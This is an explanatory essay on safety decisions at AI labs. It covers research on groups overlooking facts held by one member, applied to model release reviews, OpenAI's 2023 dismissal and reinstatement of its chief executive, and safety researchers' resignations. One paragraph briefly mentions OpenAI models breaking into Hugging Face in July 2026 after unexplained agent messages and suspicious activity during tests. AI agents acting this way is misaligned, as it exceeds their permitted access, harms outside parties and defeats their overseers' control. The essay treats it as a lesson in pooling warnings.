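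Groups can ignore a fact even after someone mentions it. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, recorded students working on a similar hiring problem. The title quotes a student who had been nodding along to facts that were missing from her own sheet. A groupmate then admitted to doing the same. In about 30% of the groups the researchers examined, nobody acknowledged such a fact in the first discussion even when someone brought it up.

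People also give less weight to facts that contradict their first impression. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants misleading partial information and then a written discussion that contained all the facts, but most still missed the right answer. If Ruth, Daniel and Priya had each decided on Monday that the model was safe, reading all five facts on Tuesday might not change their minds.

Other researchers have replicated the main result several times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. According to Nicholson and colleagues, the meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they pooled more of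 their unique facts, with a correlation of 0.56. The share of the discussion spent on those facts was more weakly correlated with decision quality (0.25). So a lab should care more about whether every worrying fact comes out than about how long people spend discussing each one.

### Dissenters, real and appointed

Disagreement did not bring out the missing facts in an experiment by Stasser and Titus, although they had expected it to. In some groups, they divided the information so that half the members would favour one wrong candidate and half the other. Those groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information pointed to a single wrong candidate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

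An earlier study had only loosely controlled what each student preferred. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports a cleaner test, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. With four candidates, all three members could favor different people and still all be wrong. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member was wrong, and better still when one member was right. Having one dissenter helped as much as having all three members disagree.

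The benefit came mainly from more intense discussion, and partly from less bias towards familiar facts and existing preferences. This gives a lab a reason to listen to Ruth even if it thinks her theory about the model is wrong, because arguing with her may get Priya to mention the failed rehearsal.

When nobody disagrees, a common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job in the meeting is to argue against the favoured option. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite, supports the idea that this improves group decisions. But they point out that a devil's advocate also gives the meeting more structure, which could explain some of the improvement.

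A sincere dissenter seems to work better than an appointed devil's advocate. In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who faced someone with a genuine minority view produced more and better ideas than people who faced a devil's advocate. The obvious explanation is that colleagues can discount an argument when they know the speaker was told to make it. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that such experiments measure how individuals think after meeting a dissenting view, and the effect may differ when a group has to debate and reach a decision together.

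Assigning group members to dissent has had mixed results in hidden-profile tasks. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had each member argue for a different candidate. This brought out more of the unshared facts, but Nicholson and colleagues note that the decisions were no better.

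A lab would therefore be mistaken to treat an appointed critic as a replacement for the researcher who actually thinks the model is dangerous. The critic is most useful when everyone agrees, and knows only the facts that other people have shared, while the researcher may know one that nobody else has seen.

### Facts before verdicts

In most meetings, people begin by saying what they think the group should do. Nicholson and colleagues examined the transcripts of 17 groups and found that 14 opened by asking each member for their choice.

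Two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, which Nicholson and colleagues describe, suggest that groups should not start by sharing their preferences. In one, participants worked alone, and some of them read invented preferences attributed to their fellow group members. Of those who read preferences, 28% found the right answer, compared with 61% of those who did not. Reading the preferences lowered accuracy even when one of them was correct. In the other experiment, groups meeting face to face solved the problem 40% of the time when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% of the time when they exchanged preferences first.

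These results complicate the popular advice to write down an estimate before a meeting. A private estimate protects Ruth's view from the first confident speaker and leaves a record that she disagreed. But if the meeting opens with everyone reading out their numbers, it may turn into a negotiation over them. Forming an opinion early can also hurt the group's decision. In an experiment by Reimer and colleagues, also described by Nicholson and colleagues, groups that first saw the problem together did better than groups whose members had already made up their minds. Reviewers who have worked with a model for weeks can't start fresh like that.

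A sensible compromise is for reviewers to write down their estimates and the facts behind them, share only the facts at first, and reveal the estimates after discussing every fact. Ruth's note would then begin with the rising test score and leave out her 75%. This recommendation is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested the full procedure.

The same goes for asking leaders to speak last. If hearing an equal's preference can do so much harm, hearing the chief executive's could well do more. At the furniture company, a member of one management team told Edmondson that people tried to work out what their leader wanted to hear before saying what they thought. But the students in Nicholson and colleagues' discussions had no leader. Having the chief executive speak last would also achieve little at a lab where they have already announced the launch date.

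Nicholson and colleagues review studies of other changes to the meeting. Groups shared more information and made better decisions when it was clear who knew what, and when they had to rank every option. Increasing their accountability to an outside audience improved neither sharing nor decisions, which is a slight reason to doubt that outside auditors would improve a lab's internal discussions simply by watching. Auditors may still be valuable for other reasons, such as finding the missing fact themselves.

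### Imagining that the release went wrong

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein developed, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Daniel could then mention the extra tools without opposing the release, because everyone would be looking for reasons it went badly.

The idea of a premortem draws on a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on "prospective hindsight". They argued that people work harder to explain an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as possible. Even if they do, their explanations may be wrong, and a group that produces them may not make a better decision. As of 2021, Nicholson and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested whether a premortem reduces bias in an organisation's decisions.

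An experiment with 300 students in England and Portugal tested whether imagining failure helps groups correct a bad decision. Groups of four chose a candidate for president of a new university campus. Some groups then imagined that the appointment had gone badly, listed reasons and possible remedies, and decided whether to change their choice, while the others did a word puzzle. Among the groups that had initially chosen wrongly, 10 of the 33 that did the exercise corrected themselves, compared with none of the 26 that did the puzzle.

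That is a clear benefit, although 23 of the 33 groups stuck with a wrong answer. A lab would also need to know whether the exercise leads groups that are right from the start to change their answer, but the analysis left those groups out.

An earlier study in the same paper suggests that it might have. All 56 groups in that study did the exercise, so there was no control group. Of the 25 that had chosen wrongly, 11 switched to the best candidate, but 18 of the 31 that had chosen correctly switched to a worse one. The number of groups with the right answer fell from 31 to 24. The fall could be due to chance, and the problem was unusually easy, but the result isn't evidence that the exercise improved the groups' choices.

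The instructions may explain the pattern, because every group had to imagine that its own choice had failed, even if it was a good one, and no group had to do the same for the alternatives. Reviewers deciding whether to release a model could correct for this by also imagining that the lab held it back and regretted it, perhaps because a rival's less carefully developed model took its place. Ruth and Daniel would then each have to examine the possibility they find easier to dismiss.

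### The price of more objections

Techniques that bring out more objections will also bring out more mistaken ones. Suppose a lab would otherwise approve 100 releases, five of them dangerous, and a premortem changed its decisions at the rates in the study without a control group. It would stop about two of the dangerous releases and 55 of the safe ones, or roughly 25 safe releases for every dangerous one. Those rates come from students choosing a university president, so no lab should plan around them, but the calculation shows why a procedure should be judged on the good decisions it reverses as well as the bad ones it prevents.

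Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless stop does. If it means a week of further tests, 25 of them could be worth accepting to prevent one catastrophe. If each one means losing months to a competitor, executives will resist, and they may start to ignore the objections altogether. Stops are also shorter when someone can check the objection quickly. Ruth's worry about the rising test score, for instance, might take a day to settle by running the test for longer.

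In an earlier experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe, groups with a dissenting minority talked for longer and learned more from one another, but only 5% of them chose the right candidate, compared with none of the groups that agreed. When all three members preferred different candidates, 50% of groups chose the right one. But there were only three candidates, so one member of each of those groups had been right from the start.

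### From students to AI labs

An executive could fairly object that a choice between imaginary candidates reveals little about how experts decide whether to release a model. The experiments are also biased towards the lone warning, because the researchers wrote the facts and knew that the ones held by a single person pointed to the right answer. In a real lab, Ruth may have misread her test, or everyone else may know something that makes the result harmless. Researchers can use hidden-profile experiments to study how groups treat correct evidence that few members hold, but not to estimate how often a worried employee is correct.

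Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Zoom and its Discontents* reports that clinical teams meeting face to face were significantly more likely to misdiagnose a case when it contained a hidden profile. It also reports that teams communicating by computer shared unique information and made decisions about as well as teams in the same room, so remote work probably isn't the cause of missed warnings.

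Commercial pressure could make the problem worse than it is in the experiments. Students in the standard experiment leave out facts even though they gain nothing if a particular candidate wins and have no reason to hide anything. People who run a product may have a deadline and a bonus to think about. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, compared cooperative and competitive groups because people making decisions together often have competing interests.

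A lab, however, has advantages the students lacked. It has weeks instead of minutes, and it can rerun a test when two people disagree about the result. Written reports can combine facts from people who never attend the same meeting. OpenAI's Capabilities Report could do this if it included individual testers' odd observations as well as the scores. If the report left those observations out, every member of the Safety Advisory Group would see the same reassuring facts.

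None of these experiments took place at an AI company, but the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 look at least partly like a hidden profile. The agents' messages, the suspicious activity and the server crash may each have seemed manageable to the people dealing with them. It is not clear whether anyone knew about all three before the tests resumed. If someone did, the problem was judgement or authority, and pooling facts would not have solved it. Otherwise, having one person read a shared log of unexplained behaviour before any test restarted might have helped more than having someone braver about objecting.

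## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, shared concerns with the board's independent directors about how the chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the company. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Five days later he was back in charge, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

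Much of the detailed evidence comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Few of the witnesses were disinterested. Murati and Sutskever have since founded their own AI companies. Sutskever also holds a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

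### What the directors heard

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked at the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, counted as independent because they did not work there.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, excerpts). Removal became feasible when several directors left in quick succession. Toner testified that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding in her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

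The independent directors had complaints of their own. McCauley testified about "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner said the board often learned of big OpenAI news from Twitter, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Shivon Zilis, a director until earlier in 2023, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with it.

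Murati had first taken her complaints to Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document, apparently shared with him, in which she objected to constant panic and changes of priority. She also asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so she wouldn't hear them from other people. A year later she was talking to directors. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially advanced its concerns.

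After some of these conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that he had wanted the directors to know about the problem and had thought they should fire Altman. He also sent a similar memo about Brockman.

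Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he felt that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. Most employees who want to accuse a chief executive have to go through someone who reports to the chief executive. As a board member, Sutskever didn't have to, but his secrecy meant that Altman had no chance to answer.

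Sutskever did not check the accusations in his memo with the other people involved. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo repeated a story about Altman's earlier job that Murati had heard from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. One section alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving Altman feedback. Sutskever did not ask Diane Yoon, another colleague, who had been present at meetings between the two. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but he never discussed with the directors whether anyone should follow up. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me."

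One person had chosen most of the screenshots, so their number made the evidence look broader than it was, as it would with 16 employees who had all seen the same test results. Screenshots are still better evidence than rumours, since they show what somebody wrote.

### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

One section of the memo concerned safety reviews by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release in 2023. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, and someone had to decide whether it needed DSB review.

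Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had said it did not. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, relying on earlier reporting by the New Yorker. Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

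Sutskever put this in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He had not spoken to Kwon. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. In 2023 he had thought he knew, but "through secondhand knowledge". He said he had learned nothing since then that changed his view of the matter, but he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters in a case like this, and that a second-hand report should lead to further investigation.

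Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger accusation. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true.

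| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers saw no need for a DSB review | Murati's sworn account of her own conversation |
| Kwon had not said that | Murati's sworn account of what she learned from Kwon |
| Altman wanted GPT-4 Turbo to skip the review | Sutskever thought he knew Altman's position in 2023 and later realised that he had not |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the review | Musk's lawyer asserted it; Sutskever did not know |

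The top two rows are the strongest, and they would be serious even if the review took place. A review protects nobody if the chief executive can avoid it by citing legal advice that the lawyers never gave. If Altman attempted this, another executive caught it by checking. But there could be a more innocent explanation, such as Altman misunderstanding Kwon. People could also disagree in good faith about whether a new version of a reviewed model needs a fresh review. OpenAI's current framework gives that kind of question to the Safety Advisory Group, so the answer should no longer depend on one executive's account of someone else's opinion.

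### Five days in November

On 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. The board announced the decision the next day and gave one reason, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) reported that the directors also removed Brockman as chairman and that he resigned within hours. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision one minute before the public, according to an Axios report that Fortune cited.

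Murati, whose evidence had helped persuade the directors, now pressed them to justify their decision. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She testified that Murati would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, yet seemed uninterested in telling her own staff that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it.

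Both accounts may be true, because a person can complain about a boss without wanting the boss fired. The directors seem to have made Murati interim chief executive without being sure she would defend their decision.

Executives told the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer has some logic, because the nonprofit exists to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and in principle its own lab could threaten that goal. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but thought the answer at the time was "definitely" no. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the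 dismissal, resign, or watch the executive team quit.

That same weekend, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side made contact first. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately.

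OpenAI's lawyer used this episode to suggest that Toner favoured a rival. The lawyer pointed to an article Toner had published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever had thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he had supported removing Toner from the board. He disliked both the article and the merger but still voted with her, which makes it hard to explain the dismissal as a plan to help Anthropic.

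By Sunday night the directors had decided to stand by Altman's removal. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Altman texted Murati in the early hours of Monday to ask whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Directionally very bad."

Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there and that their colleagues could join them. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Fortune reported that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed by Monday morning. ITPro's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos* later put the figure at 738 of 770 (about 96%), and Field gives a final total of more than 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had written the case for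 dismissing Altman, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports from his cross-examination that his conditions included the removal of the old directors. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined the board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

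### Safety, or candour and management?

On one reading, the board was a safety check that money and staff loyalty overrode. The directors had a duty to the mission, not to investors. They had concluded they could not rely on the chief executive, partly because of what they had heard about a safety review, and they lost because the people with a financial interest in the company wanted him back. McCauley testified that doubts about the nonprofit's oversight of the business were growing just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the jury that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely.

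The other reading is that inexperienced directors mishandled a dispute about candour and management. Murati is the best witness for this view because so much of the evidence came from her. She stood by her criticisms, but called them "completely management related". She was concerned that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. Toner also testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to oversight. Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, according to *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023).

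Sutskever's criticism of the process also supports this reading. He was a director himself and had prepared much of the evidence, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that the directors had rushed because they were "inexperienced" in board matters.

Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

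The new board's inquiry also attributed the dismissal to problems of candour and management. A committee of directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman after a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The inquiry found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

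OODA Loop (2024) notes that OpenAI published only a summary of the findings from the review of Altman's removal. According to the summary, the old board's announcement accurately described its reasons, which means the directors did think Altman had not been candid. The summary includes no finding on whether he told the truth about the safety review or anything else. Taylor said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith.

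On this evidence, the dispute was mainly about candour and management. Nobody has produced a board finding that a particular model was too dangerous to release, so it would be wrong to say that employees and investors overturned one. But the two readings are closer than they look, because part-time directors learn about risk mostly from the chief executive, and McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If those doubts were justified, the board could not have judged whether a model was safe either. Records showing that GPT-4 Turbo skipped a required review would strengthen the first reading considerably, while testimony from Kwon that Altman had reported his advice fairly would weaken it.

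The staff letter is poor evidence for either side, because signing it did not necessarily mean trusting Altman or thinking the directors' concerns were wrong. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, signed it although she believed OpenAI was moving away from its commitment to safety. She told the jury she signed only because she feared what would happen without Altman. Afterwards she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and she left in late 2024 when OpenAI dissolved her team. Sutskever said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

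### What the court decided

Musk's lawsuit put all of this testimony on the public record but ended without a ruling on it. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

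The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026), so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not reach the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so. It made no finding on whether Altman had lied to Murati, whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

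A verdict on the merits might not have settled those questions either, because the claims were about money and charitable duties. Musk's lawyers brought up the dismissal largely to persuade the jury that Altman was not a credible witness, and Wang quotes the judge's warning that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The trial therefore neither cleared Altman of these accusations nor established that they are true.

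### Why the power to dismiss him failed

No one disputed the board's legal right to remove Altman, and WilmerHale found that the board had acted within that right. But the board could not make its decision last without the cooperation of people who were free to leave.

Microsoft made it much easier for OpenAI's staff to leave. Employees who quit in protest normally give up their salary and the chance to continue their work, but Microsoft offered them both, along with their old boss. In Hirschman's terms, the staff used the threat of exit as a form of voice, and the threat was credible because they had jobs to go to. Microsoft had also committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI and had paid only part of it. Mollman (2023) questioned whether OpenAI could keep operating without Microsoft's money and computing power.

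Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return. He testified that he had asked the board for clarity and made contingency plans to hire OpenAI's staff. Whatever he intended, Microsoft's offer to hire the staff left directors who cared about safety in a difficult position. If they refused to reinstate Altman, most of the staff might go on building the same kind of AI at Microsoft, beyond the nonprofit's control. Reinstating him at least kept them at a company with a nonprofit board.

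Employees with equity in OpenAI also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they stood to lose money if the company collapsed. The unsigned article *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* says that the investment firm Thrive Capital put a planned investment on hold and signalled that it would proceed only if Altman returned. It is hard to tell how much the money mattered to individual employees. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what he had thought it was worth.

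The directors could have tried to win over the staff by explaining their decision, but they were reluctant to give details even to senior executives. A fuller explanation would probably have exposed Murati and Sutskever as sources. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", but they had to choose between supporting a leader most of them knew and accepting a decision nobody would explain. The employees' letter attacked the process the board had used to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale later found much the same faults with it.

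A better explanation might have kept most employees from signing the letter even if it persuaded only a few of them. Suppose that, of 770 employees, 250 will sign whatever happens, another 250 will sign once 200 colleagues have, and 250 more will sign once 450 have, because by then they expect the company to collapse. The letter gets 750 signatures, although only a third of the staff objected strongly enough to sign on their own. If an explanation persuades 60 of the first group not to sign, the letter gets only 190 signatures, too few for the second group to join. These numbers are invented, and the real first group may have been much larger because Altman was popular.

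Relying on so few sources further weakened the board's position. The directors lost their main source of evidence and their interim chief executive when Murati publicly sided with Altman, then lost the memo's author and one of their four votes when Sutskever followed. Interviews with Kwon, Yoon and the others named in the memo might have given the board evidence that did not depend on Murati and Sutskever, and might also have shown that some of the accusations were wrong.

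A wider inquiry would have been hard to hide from Altman, and Sutskever believed Altman would have stopped it. The directors could perhaps have suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated, but that might have set off the same revolt.

In a 2024 podcast clip that Molo played in court, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him afterwards, he pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. OpenAI's current safety committee can halt a release, and that power may be easier to use than the power to fire Altman, because employees would not have to choose between the directors and their chief executive.

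## Why do safety researchers resign, and what do their resignations change?

OpenAI's employees were able to bring Altman back in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave together. A researcher who resigns alone has much less power, since a lab can usually carry on without any one person. Several have resigned over safety anyway, and some have influenced the public more than they influenced their managers.

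### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela and several senior colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei has said the group believed that AI would keep improving as companies trained bigger models, and that bigger models would not become safe without separate work on alignment. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied leaving because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

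Amodei had more influence inside OpenAI than most dissenters because he ran its research. In a 2023 memo to the directors, Sutskever criticised Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman dismissed. Much of the memo was second-hand, but if this part is right, the split was about power as well as safety.

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next eight months. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI probably helped make such frameworks normal. It also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and people at both companies now cite the competition as a reason not to slow down. People who disagree about whether the departure made AI safer can all cite Anthropic as evidence, because nobody can observe what the industry would look like if the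 founders had stayed.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing his departure. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

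The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team was then due 20 units over four years, but the announcement did not set an amount for each year. If OpenAI spread the units evenly, the team would get 5 a year. If the company's total use had grown to 200 units a year, that would be 2.5% of its computing power, and OpenAI could still argue that it was keeping its word. It could also have left most of the 20 units until the fourth year. A researcher who complained in the first year would have had no agreed figure to cite.

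Altman responded that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Later that month the board set up the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. The timing suggests the departures contributed to this decision, but the committee gained firm power to halt a release more than a year later, through OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

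Leike joined Anthropic to continue working on alignment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, followed in August 2024. Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. Both accounts could be true, since the two men led the work at different times, but Schulman's is a reason not to treat every move from OpenAI to Anthropic as a protest.

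### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He told a Senate subcommittee that he left partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly "so I could speak more freely" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). He had earlier urged Sam Altman to move the company's effort towards safety. By his account in The New York Times, Altman agreed but little changed.

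To speak freely, he had to refuse to sign the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff. These included a non-disparagement agreement, which permanently barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign, which was a threat to take back the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. It could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales that were their main chance to turn a stake in a private company into cash.

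Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He mentioned his choice on an online forum, and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticisms. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, but it does not prove that he knew about the clause, because executives sign many papers without reading them closely.

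Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and dropped those terms from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. This change is the easiest to trace to a resignation, perhaps because he had exposed a specific clause that OpenAI could remove without delaying a model.

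The agreements also make earlier departures harder to interpret. An employee who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have had a large sum of money at stake.

### The loss of safety staff in 2024

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, and that departures over a few months had left only about 16. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up". The figures are a former employee's estimate and depend on whom he counted as a safety researcher. They also don't separate people who left in protest from those who left for better offers or the few whom OpenAI dismissed.

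Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years. His reasons were much milder than Leike's. He wanted to write about more subjects than he could while OpenAI reviewed his work, and he thought people would trust his policy advice more if he worked outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. OpenAI dissolved his team, which included Rosie Campbell. Brundage later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

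Steven Adler, who had led work on testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, left in November 2024. The following January, he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would face pressure to speed up when others cut corners. A manager at OpenAI could have offered him little to stay, because his complaint was about the whole race. A lab can satisfy someone in Leike's position with more chips, but only an agreement between companies, or a law, would have met Adler's concern.

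### Mrinank Sharma

Until 2026, most public criticism from departing researchers was about OpenAI, and they often moved to Anthropic. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore) reports that Sharma had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

Sharma warned in his letter that "the world is in peril". In a passage quoted in The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as at Anthropic. He was proud of his work on internal transparency mechanisms meant to help the company live by its values.

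But he did not identify a decision that he thought Anthropic had got wrong, so readers could not check his accusation. Judging by the letter's view count, more than seven million people may have seen it. Later the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but linking that to the letter would be a guess.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, rather than on safety. In three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he had helped build the abilities he came to fear. He announced his decision in seven posts on X, which Revkin reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026).

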